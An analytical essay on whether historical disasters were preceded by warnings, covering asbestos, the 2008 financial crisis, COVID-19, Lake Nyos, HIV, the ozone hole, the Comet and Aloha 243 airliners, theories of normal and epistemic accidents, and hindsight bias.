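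| Hazard | First warning | Evidence at the time | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, by a British factory inspector | Harm to workers' health; jagged particles seen under a microscope | British dust rules in 1931; full ban in 1999 | 33 years; 101 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1924–25, by American doctors and scientists | Deaths among workers making the additive | US limits from the 1970s; ban for road vehicles in 1996 | About 50 years; about 70 years |
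| Mercury at Minamata | 1956, by doctors at the factory's hospital | Patients with an unexplained disease of the nervous system | The factory stopped using the process in 1968 | 12 years |

In all three cases people were already ill when the warning came. Unlike Boisjoly, who predicted the first harm, the doctors and inspectors recognised harm that had begun and would continue. That made the mechanism easier to identify, at least in part. It also meant that even an immediate response would have been too late for some victims.

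The longest delays are somewhat misleading because what people knew changed over time. The inspector in 1898 knew that the dust damaged workers' health, but not that it caused mesothelioma, a cancer that can appear decades after exposure. Researchers established that link only around 1960. The Agency's preface says that society was "taken by surprise" by asbestos, a few lines before it gives the date of the first warning. Both statements can be true if the warning was about one disease and the surprise was another. Measured from 1960, the delay before the British ban was still about 40 years.

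Workers' deaths in the 1920s showed that the concentrated additive in leaded petrol was poisonous, but not that exhaust fumes would harm the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in 1925 that lead from exhaust would poison people slowly and without their noticing. His warning was closer to what happened, but the evidence for it was weaker than the evidence that the additive was poisonous. At Minamata, researchers did not identify mercury as the probable cause of the poisonings until 1959, so for the first three years nobody could say with confidence what the factory had to stop releasing.

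The Agency thinks a lack of political will delayed action more than a lack of trusted information did. The burden of prevention usually comes soon and falls on people who can object to it, such as a manufacturer, while the harm from doing nothing comes later and is spread over people who may not know they are affected.

These histories can't show how often people ignore such warnings, because the editors chose mainly cases of neglected warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes most cases in both volumes as "false negatives", which it defines as cases where early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. For the second volume, the editors chose topics with help from an advisory board, the Agency's scientific committee and an academy of environmental health researchers. They also added a study of alleged false alarms to fill a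 gap they acknowledged.

### How the two kinds of danger differ

| | Recurrent natural hazards | New technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Public forecasters, seismologists, journalists and emergency planners | Engineers inside the company or agency, factory inspectors, doctors who treat the first victims |
| How specific the warning is | Often gives the place, size and rough frequency, but may miss weak points in the defences | Often identifies the part or substance, but rarely a convincing probability |
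| How long before the harm | Years for the general danger; hours or days for a storm | Eight years for the booster joint, one night for the cold; slow harms have often begun already |
| Who has to prove the case | Officials readily accept storm forecasts, but may want proof of a hazard without a local precedent | Usually the person who warns, once the technology is in use |

The difference in who warns is probably the most reliable, because it follows from how people get their information. Anyone can look at a map of New Orleans, but only someone with access to the used boosters could see the black grease. An insider also depends on the company to pass the warning on. Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint, but he told the Commission he had not said so "to the right people".

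The evidence on the burden of proof is much weaker, because it comes from one launch and a few slow harms that the editors chose for their delays. TEPCO's executives also asked for more study of a tsunami that their own engineers had calculated, even though tsunamis are one of Japan's oldest hazards. The lack of a local precedent may matter more than whether the danger is natural or technological.

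The two categories also overlap. Katrina and Fukushima were natural hazards that became much worse because floodwalls and power supplies failed. Challenger was a technological failure that depended on the weather. The comparison can't show which kind of disaster more often follows a warning. To find out for slow harms, researchers would have to take a list of products at the time they went on sale, including the many that proved safe, and look for early warnings about each one.

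## Were the 2008 crisis and COVID-19 predicted, or only crises like them?

People mostly predicted crises like the 2008 crash and COVID-19 rather than those specific events. Several economists publicly forecast that American house prices would fall and cause a recession, but very few described the run on short-term loans that turned mortgage losses into a worldwide panic. Health experts had warned of a pandemic for years, but governments had mainly planned for influenza, and COVID-19 spread differently. Hardly anyone before 2008 or 2020 had knowledge as specific as Boisjoly's of which shuttle joint might fail.

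### Falling house prices

After the crash, senior officials often said that nobody had seen it coming. Dirk Bezemer, an economist at Groningen University, checked this in *No One Saw This Coming* (2009). He wanted to leave out people who predict a crash every year and are eventually right, as a stopped clock is right twice a day. He therefore set four conditions:

- The forecasters explained how they had reached their conclusion.
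- They predicted a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and explained the link.
- They made the prediction themselves, in public.
- They gave some idea of when it would happen.

Twelve people passed, including a graduate student. Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, wrote in 2005 that further rises in share and house prices could eventually lead to "another, possibly worldwide, recession". He didn't think this was inevitable, but he thought the risk was much more serious than most people acknowledged. In August 2006 he and Karl Case wrote that there was a significant risk of foreclosures, "serious trouble in financial markets" and a recession.

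Nouriel Roubini of New York University predicted in the summer of 2005 that house prices would probably fall by at least 30% in real terms within three years. A year later he wrote that the housing slump was enough to cause a recession by itself. He also suggested that the troubles of subprime lenders, which lent to people with poor credit records, might be "the proverbial canary in the mine".

These were good forecasts. House prices fell, subprime lenders got into trouble early, and a recession officially began in December 2007. The details were less accurate, as prices took longer than three years to fall as far as Roubini had predicted. Dean Baker, who ran a Washington think tank, expected the American economy to shrink by 0.7% in 2007, but it grew by about 2%.

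Some forecasters also expected the dollar to collapse. In early 2005 Roubini and another economist, Brad Setser, argued that foreign central banks might soon stop financing America's deficits, which would push the dollar down and interest rates up. Peter Schiff, a stockbroker on Bezemer's list, predicted a dollar crisis. The opposite happened in the autumn of 2008, when frightened investors bought dollars and American government bonds.

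Bezemer applied his conditions generously. He included Kurt Richebächer, an investment newsletter writer who had said in September 2001 that the housing bubble would burst "in the foreseeable future", about five years too early. He also credited Stephen Keen with predicting a recession in Australia, partly because official forecasters in early 2009 expected output to fall that year, but Australia's economy grew.

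Bezemer's main argument that these twelve weren't just lucky is that they all paid close attention to debt and who owed it, whereas lucky guessers would have little theory in common. But the list includes Fred Harrison, a British writer who predicted the date almost exactly, using a theory that property prices follow an 18-year cycle. Bezemer also didn't count people who had the same worries about debt and predicted crashes that never came.

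### The run on short-term funding

Falling house prices can explain a recession, but to explain why so many large financial firms got into trouble within a few weeks of each other in September 2008, we also need to look at how those firms borrowed.

Large investment banks owned long-term assets, such as mortgage-backed securities, and paid for them partly with loans that lasted a night or a few weeks, so they had to keep renewing the loans. Many of these loans were "repos", in which the bank sells a security and promises to buy it back soon at a slightly higher price. If the bank doesn't pay, the lender keeps the security. Firms also sold commercial paper, a short-term IOU without such a guarantee. Both are wholesale funding, meaning the money comes from other institutions and not from ordinary depositors.

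Suppose a bank uses $50 billion of mortgage securities as collateral for repos, and lenders advance 98 cents for each dollar of their value. House prices fall. The lenders can't tell which securities are bad, so they advance only 90 cents. The bank must find $4 billion at once, even if every homeowner is still paying. It sells securities, and so do other banks in the same position. The securities fall in price, which makes the lenders more nervous, and they cut their advances again.

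Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, three Republican members of the official inquiry, wrote in their dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, that many managers had put their firms "on a hair trigger" by relying on overnight borrowing. In their account, the firms also had too little capital, so "seemingly manageable" mortgage losses could bring down large ones. Ten large institutions failed, nearly failed or changed their structure in September 2008.

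Economists disagree about how much each cause mattered. When the Kent Clark Center asked a panel to rate twelve possible causes, Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave funding runs a 5 and global imbalances in savings and investment a 1. Hennessey and his colleagues thought global imbalances were the most important macroeconomic cause, because cheap money from abroad had fed the credit bubble. If they are right, the people who predicted a dollar collapse were right that the imbalances were dangerous but wrong about what they would cause.

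### Who described the run?

Raghuram Rajan came closest. In August 2005, when he was the IMF's chief economist, he spoke to central bankers at Jackson Hole in Wyoming. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, gives the full argument:

1. Fund managers gain a lot when their investments do well and lose less when they do badly, so they have a reason to take risks.
2. The easiest risks to hide from investors are "tail risks", which bring in a steady income and very occasionally cause a huge loss. Selling guarantees against default is an example.
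3. Managers also copy each other, because investors will excuse a loss that everyone else has made too.
4. Low interest rates make both habits worse, since managers have to take more risk to earn the same return.
5. In earlier crises banks had supplied cash to everyone else. They might be unable to do so again, because they keep the riskiest part of many loans they sell. If they stopped trusting one another, "the inter-bank market could freeze up".

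Much of this came true. The insurer AIG had sold $79 billion of guarantees on mortgage securities and needed a government rescue, according to CNNMoney's *Financial crisis was avoidable* (2011). Banks became afraid to lend to each other. But Rajan gave no date, and he mentioned risky mortgages only as an example of what banks would supply during a boom. He thought a "catastrophic meltdown" had become more likely but was still improbable, and that changes in finance had made the world better off overall.

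He gave a mechanism warning to people with the power to act, and he also proposed measures. In the speech, *The Greenspan Era* (2005), he suggested that fund managers should have to keep perhaps a tenth of their pay in their own funds until a year after they left. In the paper, he added that supervisors could make banks lend less against each house after a long rise in prices.

The audience heard Rajan and disagreed. Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied the same morning with *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005), in which he defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine". Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, had great faith in private interest and technological change. That October, he told a group of economists that complex new instruments had made the financial system more "resilient". Bezemer quotes that speech as an example of the official view.

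Bezemer left Rajan off his list because Rajan hadn't said when trouble would come. He excluded Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, for the same reason. Borio had suggested in 2004 that the growth of markets for selling assets might make funding crises more likely, not less. So the best-known list of people who foresaw the crisis omits two of those who came closest to describing how it would happen.

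### Was the financial crisis avoidable?

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the 2008 crisis was avoidable, but its ten members produced three reports (R Street Institute, 2018). The six Democratic appointees mainly blamed too little government intervention. Keith Hennessey and two other Republicans blamed many interacting causes. The fourth Republican, Peter Wallison, blamed too much intervention.

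The majority had evidence of warnings from inside the industry. For example, a veteran Citigroup banker said the firm kept loosening its mortgage standards despite his warnings, according to KUNC's *The Crisis Reports* (2011). Hennessey told the same reporters that the crisis was "certainly not foreseen" and that he didn't know whether anyone could have foreseen it.

The dissenters' best evidence was that Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and that large firms failed in European countries that often had stricter rules than the United States. The tighter American regulation the majority wanted might therefore not have been enough.

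Hennessey was wrong if he meant that nobody foresaw a housing crash and a recession, but he was nearly right about the run. A crisis can be avoidable even if it isn't foreseeable. If regulators had made financial firms hold much more capital, the firms could have absorbed larger losses without anyone needing to know in advance where the losses would come from.

### Warnings before COVID-19

Warnings of a pandemic were common before 2020. Erik Dahl, who argues that only specific warnings stop attacks, lists several in *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (2020). Others came from government exercises and, after the outbreak began, from White House officials.

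| Date | Who gave the warning | What it specified |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Dan Coats, US director of national intelligence | A flu pandemic or another large outbreak of contagious disease |
| January–August 2019 | Crimson Contagion, a US government exercise | A new influenza spreading from China; 110 million Americans ill and 586,000 dead; shortages of equipment |
| September 2019 | The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, convened by the WHO and the World Bank | A fast-moving respiratory disease that might kill 50 to 80 million people |
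| October 2019 | An exercise at Johns Hopkins University | A new coronavirus, with severe economic and social disruption |
| 29 January 2020 | Peter Navarro, a White House adviser | This virus, which might become a pandemic and endanger millions of American lives |
| 30 January 2020 | World Health Organization | This virus; countries should find cases early, isolate them and trace their contacts |

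All the 2019 warnings described the disease only in general terms. The Johns Hopkins exercise used a virus from the right family, but organisers choose a scenario for what it can teach, not because they expect it to happen. Crimson Contagion was more specific about the response. Like the Hurricane Pam exercise in Louisiana, it identified problems that officials would soon face, including a shortage of protective equipment.

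Witnesses told members of Congress in the summer of 2018 that the United States was still unprepared, and the Trump administration's own health security strategy identified unmet needs in 2019, according to Think Global Health.

### Planning for influenza

After an outbreak of bird flu in Asia, the US government published a 12-page strategy for pandemic influenza in 2005 and a 227-page plan to carry it out in 2006, as The American Scholar's *Pandemic Preparation* recounts. Britain wrote its own influenza strategy in 2011. A witness told the country's COVID-19 inquiry that officials relied on this strategy so heavily that they did not plan for pandemics caused by other viruses. Britain's 2018 risk assessment, which Ikani cites, scored pandemic influenza 5 out of 5 for impact and new infectious diseases 3.

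The choice of virus mattered because people with influenza are contagious for a shorter time than people with COVID-19, less often pass it on without symptoms, and could be treated with existing antiviral drugs. A plan that relies on people noticing that they are ill can work against one virus and fail against another that spreads more often without symptoms. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others, and that everybody isolates perfectly as soon as they feel ill. If 10% of infections come from people without symptoms, each case leads to 0.3 new ones and the outbreak dies out. If half do, each case leads to 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing.

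In 2016, British officials held an exercise called Alice to prepare for an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease. But MERS spreads mainly from people who are visibly ill, so even an excellent plan for it could have failed to account for spread by people without symptoms.

General measures of preparedness did not reveal the problem either. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States the best-prepared country in the world, as *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID-19* notes.

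### Did the specific warning come too late?

Dahl argues that general warnings were plentiful but did little good, because leaders hear about so many dangers. Coats's testimony in January 2019 covered cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change as well as pandemics. Dahl asks in Just Security's *Lessons from COVID-19* where policy-makers who wanted to act on the testimony would have started.

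Specific information about COVID-19 was slow to arrive. Chinese officials held back reports in the first weeks, and few countries could test widely. A US Senate committee found that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention missed at least half of the cases that entered the country in January and February 2020. The intelligence officer who first briefed President Trump on the virus, on 23 January, told him it "did not appear that deadly".

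In 2020 Dahl thought the intelligence agencies had done well at reporting and sharing what they knew. But by 2023 he wrote that they had done little more than repeat public information, some of it misleading.

Dahl's third factor is that leaders were not receptive. Parker and Stern (2022) focus on this factor in *The Trump Administration and the COVID-19 crisis*, asking why the administration was slow "despite ample warning". They look for answers in psychology, the way government agencies work, and competition for space on the political agenda. As an example of such competition, Dahl recalls that Washington's attention in January 2020 was on Trump's impeachment.

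The dates support Parker and Stern for the period after late January. On 7 February Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus spread through the air and was deadlier than "strenuous flus". According to *Is COVID-19 the end of US hegemony?*, a memo to the president on 23 February, which Navarro is believed to have written, recommended spending more on ventilators and protective equipment. The federal emergency agency began supplying states and hospitals only in late March, according to *United States response to the COVID-19 pandemic, January–November 2020*. The administration had, however, set up a task force on 29 January and declared a public health emergency two days later.

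By the end of January, the virus was probably starting to spread inside the United States, so it was too late to keep it out. But there was still time to order masks and build up testing. The February memo gave enough warning to do both, and the response to it was inadequate.

As Dahl says, Trump's attitude can't be the whole explanation, because many other governments were slow too. Ikani graded the British warning process a complete failure in passing warnings on and a significant failure in both its analysis and the political response. After the 2016 exercises, officials reported that Britain was not ready for a severe pandemic and needed to share information better, but in 2020 government departments still didn't share data well. Officials and scientists also settled too easily on letting the virus spread in a controlled way until enough people were immune.

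Some of these grades are debatable. Agreeing on a bad strategy is more a failure of judgement than of communication, and scientists were talking to ministers. Blaming analysts for not predicting the course of a new virus is also harsh. It would be fairer to expect them to have asked what would happen if the next pandemic was not influenza, particularly after the SARS coronavirus outbreak of 2003.

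### What could a general warning have justified?

A general warning can justify raising bank capital or stockpiling masks, because both precautions work against many versions of the same danger. A bank whose capital equals 3% of its assets is insolvent once those assets lose more than 3% of their value, whether the cause is mortgages, shipping loans or fraud. With 10% it would survive the same loss. Extra capital would have given lenders less reason to panic, though it would not have stopped them from panicking.

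Rajan had doubts about relying on capital rules because lending could move to firms that nobody supervised. To use capital as a general precaution, regulators would therefore have needed to apply the rules well beyond ordinary banks.

A medical stockpile is a poor general precaution if officials fill it for one disease. Influenza drugs, for instance, are of little use against a coronavirus.

Surveillance can turn a general warning into a specific one, but governments had let some of it lapse. In September 2019, the United States cut off funding for PREDICT, a programme that looked for animal viruses that might infect people. Canada's early-warning network for outbreaks seems to have been inactive in the months before the pandemic. A British parliamentary inquiry, quoted by Ikani, found that long-term preparation was "constantly prone to being sacrificed" to short-term demands.

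The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that general warnings can lead to useful preparation. Research that began after SARS helped American government scientists quickly identify which part of the new virus a vaccine should target. Fear of an influenza pandemic had sped up work on mRNA vaccines, which give the body instructions for making a harmless piece of a virus. A 2006 law let the government pay for several candidate vaccines at once. The people who funded this work were mostly worried about other diseases, but it still saved years when COVID-19 appeared.

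## Which catastrophes came without warning?

Few catastrophes turn out to have had no warning of any kind, because a thorough search can usually find a legend, a novel or a newspaper column about something similar. But several disasters caused harm in a way nobody had described beforehand. For Lake Nyos and HIV, scientists didn't know the danger existed until it had killed people.

### Lake Nyos

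On the evening of 21 August 1986, a cloud of carbon dioxide burst out of Lake Nyos, a crater lake in north-west Cameroon, flowed downhill and suffocated at least 1,700 people. Tuttle, Clark and colleagues (1987), an American team that investigated the disaster, concluded in *The 21 August 1986 Lake Nyos Gas Disaster, Cameroon* that the gas had come from magma deep underground. The gas had dissolved in groundwater and collected at the bottom of the lake, where the weight of the water above kept it dissolved, as a cap keeps the gas in a bottle of soda water. Then something, perhaps a landslide, pushed some of the deep water upwards. Gas bubbled out of it, and the bubbles drew up more water.

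The team found no earlier change in the lake that could have alerted anyone. George Kling, an American lake scientist, had sampled Nyos the year before, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Defusing Africa’s Killer Lakes*. He had no boat, so he took water from the shore, and it showed no sign of the gas below.

The Nyos disaster may have had an ignored warning at Lake Monoun, about 95 km away, where a similar cloud killed 37 people in August 1984. Cameroon's government and the US Agency for International Development asked Haraldur Sigurdsson, a volcanologist at the University of Rhode Island, to find out why (Eby and Evans 2006). When he pulled up a bottle of water from deep in the lake, the lid popped off. He wrote a paper describing "a hitherto unknown natural hazard" that could wipe out entire towns and sent it to the journal Science a few months before the Nyos disaster, but the journal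 rejected it as far-fetched.

The paper came close to warning about the mechanism, but it doesn't seem to have pointed to Nyos, and Sigurdsson did not expect another disaster soon. He wrote in a university magazine, quoted by the Austin American-Statesman (1986), that such an event was extremely rare because it required "highly unusual lake chemistry" and a trigger. The source of the gas was also unsettled. The Miami Herald (1986) reported that Sigurdsson and a colleague attributed the gas at Monoun to chemical reactions involving dust from the Sahara, whereas Sigurdsson (1987), in *Lethal gas bursts from Cameroon Crater Lakes*, traced it to the Earth's mantle. The head of the American agency that had asked for the investigation apparently hadn't heard either explanation. Four days after the Nyos disaster, he told reporters that the gas suspected in 1984 was cyanide.

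Someone could have sampled the water in Cameroon's other deep crater lakes in the two years between the Lake Monoun disaster of 1984 and the Lake Nyos disaster of 1986. Before Monoun, the only warnings were legends. Some peoples in the area told of lakes that rose, sank or exploded, and had a rule that houses near a lake must stand on high ground. The rule worked in 1986, when people on high ground survived, but many newer settlers did not follow it. In the legends, lakes also moved from place to place, so an official could hardly have known which parts to believe.

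### HIV

On 5 June 1981 the US Centers for Disease Control reported that five young gay men in Los Angeles had developed a rare pneumonia. These were the first recognised cases of AIDS, which has since killed more than 40 million people. Genetic comparisons suggest that the main strain of HIV, the virus that causes it, passed from chimpanzees to people in central Africa early in the twentieth century. It had therefore been spreading for decades before any doctor described the disease. People usually stayed well for years after catching HIV and then died of other infections, so there was no obvious outbreak.

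There had been general warnings about new viruses. In 1967 the Marburg virus passed from imported monkeys to laboratory workers in Europe, and the next year the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote in the Washington Post that humanity had narrowly escaped a pandemic. Other experts were less worried. In 1972 the Australian virologist and Nobel laureate Macfarlane Burnet thought the future of infectious disease would probably be "very dull", though he allowed that a dangerous new disease might emerge.

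Nobody seems to have predicted a sexually transmitted virus that slowly destroys the immune system. HIV is a retrovirus, and researchers did not report the first retrovirus known to infect people until 1980, so a virologist in 1975 would have had little basis for a more specific warning than Lederberg's.

No one predicted the emergence of HIV, but people gave specific warnings about part of its spread once they had seen the first cases. By January 1983 the Centers for Disease Control suspected that blood products were spreading the disease, and some of its scientists urged blood banks to screen donors with an existing hepatitis test. Most blood banks declined, and many more patients caught the virus before a test for HIV itself became available in 1985.

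### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the bomb's designers expected an explosion equal to five or six million tons of TNT, but it was equal to fifteen million. Radioactive fallout landed on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and on a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

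The designers misjudged the physics of the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses with deuterium and releases a great deal of energy. The designers expected the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, to contribute very little. But a fast enough neutron also breaks lithium-7 into tritium and helium, so much of the lithium-7 became fuel too.

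The size of the explosion surprised everyone. No warning about lithium-7 seems to have come to light, although physicists could probably have discovered the problem in a laboratory by firing fast neutrons at a sample. Forecasters did warn about the weather. At a briefing around midnight, a few hours before the test, they reported that winds at some altitudes were blowing towards Rongelap. The commanders went ahead, though they should have expected fallout in that direction.

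### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, but high in the atmosphere sunlight breaks them up and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone and comes out unchanged:

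Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step needs single oxygen atoms, which are common only at great heights. Chemists also knew that most of the chlorine would end up in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. They therefore forecast that the world would lose several per cent of its ozone over many decades. But in May 1985, three British scientists reported that October ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s.

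The forecasts had left out reactions on the surface of ice. In the dark Antarctic winter, the upper air becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form. The two harmless compounds react with each other on the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone quickly through a different cycle that doesn't require single oxygen atoms.

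There were hints beforehand. The Japanese researcher Shigeru Chubachi presented unusually low Antarctic ozone readings at a conference in 1984. An American satellite had also measured low values, which the processing software flagged as probable errors. Also in 1984, Rowland's own group presented evidence that the two compounds react on surfaces. Nobody seems to have combined these findings to predict a hole over Antarctica.

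Molina and Rowland identified the mechanism of slow ozone loss in their warning, but they warned of the ozone hole only in general terms. Their mistake mattered less than the Castle Bravo designers' mistake because both kinds of ozone loss had the same remedy. A government that had stopped CFC production in 1975 to prevent the slow loss would also have done most of what it could to prevent the hole.

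### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 56 people. Repeated pressurisation had weakened the metal of their cabins, which then burst.

De Havilland's engineers had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and it went through more than 16,000 pressurisations before it failed. The two aircraft broke up after only about 1,290 and 900 flights. The engineers had already used the same section to check the cabin's strength, by pumping it up to roughly twice its normal pressure. They didn't realise that this had stretched the metal at the corners of the windows and made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins the company sold.

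Aircraft designers knew that metal fatigue was dangerous. Nevil Shute, an aeronautical engineer, had published a novel in 1948, *No Highway*, about a new airliner whose tail breaks off because of it. After the January crash, the airline stopped flying its Comets and changed everything it thought might have caused the accident. It resumed flights in March, and the second aircraft broke up about two weeks later. Investigators then put a Comet in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly until it failed, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. De Havilland would probably have found the fault before selling any aircraft if it had run the same test on a cabin that had not already been overloaded.

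### Normal accidents and epistemic accidents

Two sociologists have argued that some accidents with new technology are unavoidable. One of them, Charles Perrow, described "normal accidents", in which several small failures, each harmless by itself, combine in a way that nobody expected. By "normal" he meant inevitable, not common. In a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, he wrote that most accidents in risky systems came from a preventable major failure, and only a "substantial minority" from such combinations. He thought normal accidents were most likely in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

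His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A fault in a filter system interrupted the flow of cooling water. Valves on the backup supply had been left closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown they were closed. Then a relief valve stuck open while another light indicated that it had shut, and the operators misjudged what was happening in the reactor.

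John Downer described another kind of accident, the "epistemic accident," in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010). It happens because engineers hold a belief about a technology that is reasonable on the available evidence but false. He argued that tests can't rule this out because every test simplifies the world. Engineers have to decide which conditions to reproduce, and they base that decision partly on the theory they are trying to test. In the clearest cases, no feasible test would have exposed the mistake.

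| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Several small failures combine unexpectedly | A reasonable belief is false |
| Where it is likeliest | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Designs that go well beyond past experience |
| Will the same accident happen again? | Probably not | Probably, until somebody finds the false belief |
| What engineers learn | Little that is new about any one part | That they must correct a theory |

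The Comet fits Downer's definition, although a feasible test would have exposed its fault. Three Mile Island is a less convincing example of an accident without a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was unharmed because it was at low power. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that built both reactors, wrote in February 1978 that the same event at full power might well have damaged the fuel, and asked for clearer instructions to operators. The company still had not sent them out when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months later. Dunn could not have listed every valve and light that would fail, but his memo was an actionable warning about the most important step in the accident.

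### Aloha Airlines flight 243

Downer's main example is a Boeing 737 that lost 18 feet (5.5 metres) of its roof over Hawaii in April 1988. A flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the plane.

Boeing's engineers believed that a tear in the fuselage would stay small. They had divided the metal skin into 10-inch panels with straps between them, which were supposed to turn a crack aside so that a flap of skin opened and let the air out safely. The design worked when they tested it by driving two 15-inch blades into a pressurised fuselage. They also pressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times without producing a major crack. That was twice the intended life of the aircraft, and more than the 89,680 flights the Aloha aircraft had made.

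But the test section was new, properly glued and dry. The Aloha aircraft had operated in salty air for 19 years, and the glue in its joints was faulty. Water got into the joints and corroded the metal, and the load moved from the glue to the rivets. Tiny cracks grew from many neighbouring rivet holes, then suddenly joined into one crack too long for the straps to stop. Downer argues that Boeing would have had to test hundreds of aircraft for decades to reproduce all this in advance.

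The Aloha accident had many precursors, which is a reason to doubt that it came without warning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes them in *Boeing 737-200*. Airlines first reported corrosion in the 737's fuselage joints in 1970, and Boeing changed the design in 1972. In 1974 Boeing advised owners of aircraft with the old design to check the joints for fatigue cracks too. It upgraded this advice to an alert in 1987, after airlines had found such cracks. The FAA then made the inspections compulsory, but only for the pair of joints that seemed most likely to crack. The Aloha aircraft failed at a different joint, which Boeing's alert had also covered.

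Aloha itself had already found a 7.5-inch crack along the same joint on another of its 737s, as the US accident investigator pointed out in a letter to the airline's president (NTSB, 1989). An inspector who had checked the accident aircraft five months before the accident could not explain what signs of corrosion he should look for. A passenger noticed a crack as she boarded but didn't mention it to the crew.

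Downer replies that these warnings are clear only in hindsight. Engineers thought that cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them, and that the straps would make any rupture safe, so a small crack looked like ordinary wear. The FAA's account partly supports him. A special inspection programme for older aircraft had left out the thin skin of the fuselage because engineers assumed that damage there would be obvious. He also says his theory doesn't depend on Aloha, because if even the best engineering knowledge is uncertain, some accidents must result from reasonable beliefs that are false.

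His first reply works for the sudden joining of the cracks, which surprised the whole industry, but not for the accident as a whole. Airlines could inspect the joint, as Boeing had asked, without understanding how cracks join. Boeing's alert identified the weak point, reached the airline and recommended a feasible inspection, which makes it an actionable warning. His second reply shows that epistemic accidents are possible but not that they are common, and he accepts that they may be few.

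In *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), Downer extends the idea to Fukushima, which he thinks was at least partly an epistemic accident because the plant's defences reflected the best seismology available when it was designed. He concedes in a footnote that this may no longer have been true by 2011. This matters because TEPCO's engineers had calculated a 15.7-metre tsunami in 2008. A belief that was reasonable when engineers designed a plant or an aircraft can become unreasonable long before it causes an accident.

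### What the unwarned cases share

Before each catastrophe that came without warning, specialists either had a theory that implied there was little danger or had no theory of the danger at all. They could often have collected the evidence that would have corrected them, but they had no reason to. For example, they could have sampled the deep water of Lake Nyos, measured how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons before the Castle Bravo test, or fatigue-tested a second Comet cabin that had not been overloaded first.

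The first disaster was therefore often the first good evidence of the danger. The gas release at Lake Monoun preceded the one at Lake Nyos, and one Comet airliner broke up before another did. In both cases, people had some time to act before the second disaster but had not worked out what caused the first. The best chance of preventing the second was to explain the first quickly and take the explanation seriously, even if it sounded far-fetched.

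Catastrophes that came without warning are probably under-represented in the record. Reporters can write a story about an old memo that predicted a disaster, but not about an archive search that found nothing. A claim that nobody gave a warning is also much harder to prove than a claim that somebody did, since a single forgotten letter can refute it. It is unclear whether the earthquakes that exceeded the hazard maps' estimates count as unwarned. Hindsight also makes any precursor look clearer than it was.

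Officials, by contrast, have reason to exaggerate their surprise. Downer admits that people could use his idea to escape blame, and he offers no simple rule for telling when they are right to invoke it.

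## How much of the pattern comes from hindsight and the choice of cases?

Hindsight explains part of the pattern, but not all of it. People who know the outcome find an old warning clearer than it was at the time and overlook the false warnings that surrounded it. Neither mistake explains why a written warning existed before the accident. The choice of cases probably causes a larger error, because writers pick disasters that had a warning and seldom look for similar warnings where nothing happened. Luck accounts for many vague predictions that came true, but very few specific ones. All of these make disasters look better predicted than they were, while secret and lost warnings have the opposite effect.

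### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once you know that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes some of the earliest experiments to measure it. Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli university students a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He listed four possible outcomes and asked how probable each had been, given the description. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented an outcome as true, with a different outcome for each group, so three of the four read something false.

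Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events. Reading the ending raised the estimate every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed much more important to students who believed the British had won than to those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

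Trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, and knowing it still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. When he asked 94 more to guess the answers of students who didn't know the ending, knowing it raised their estimates by 8.7 points. In a related study, people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

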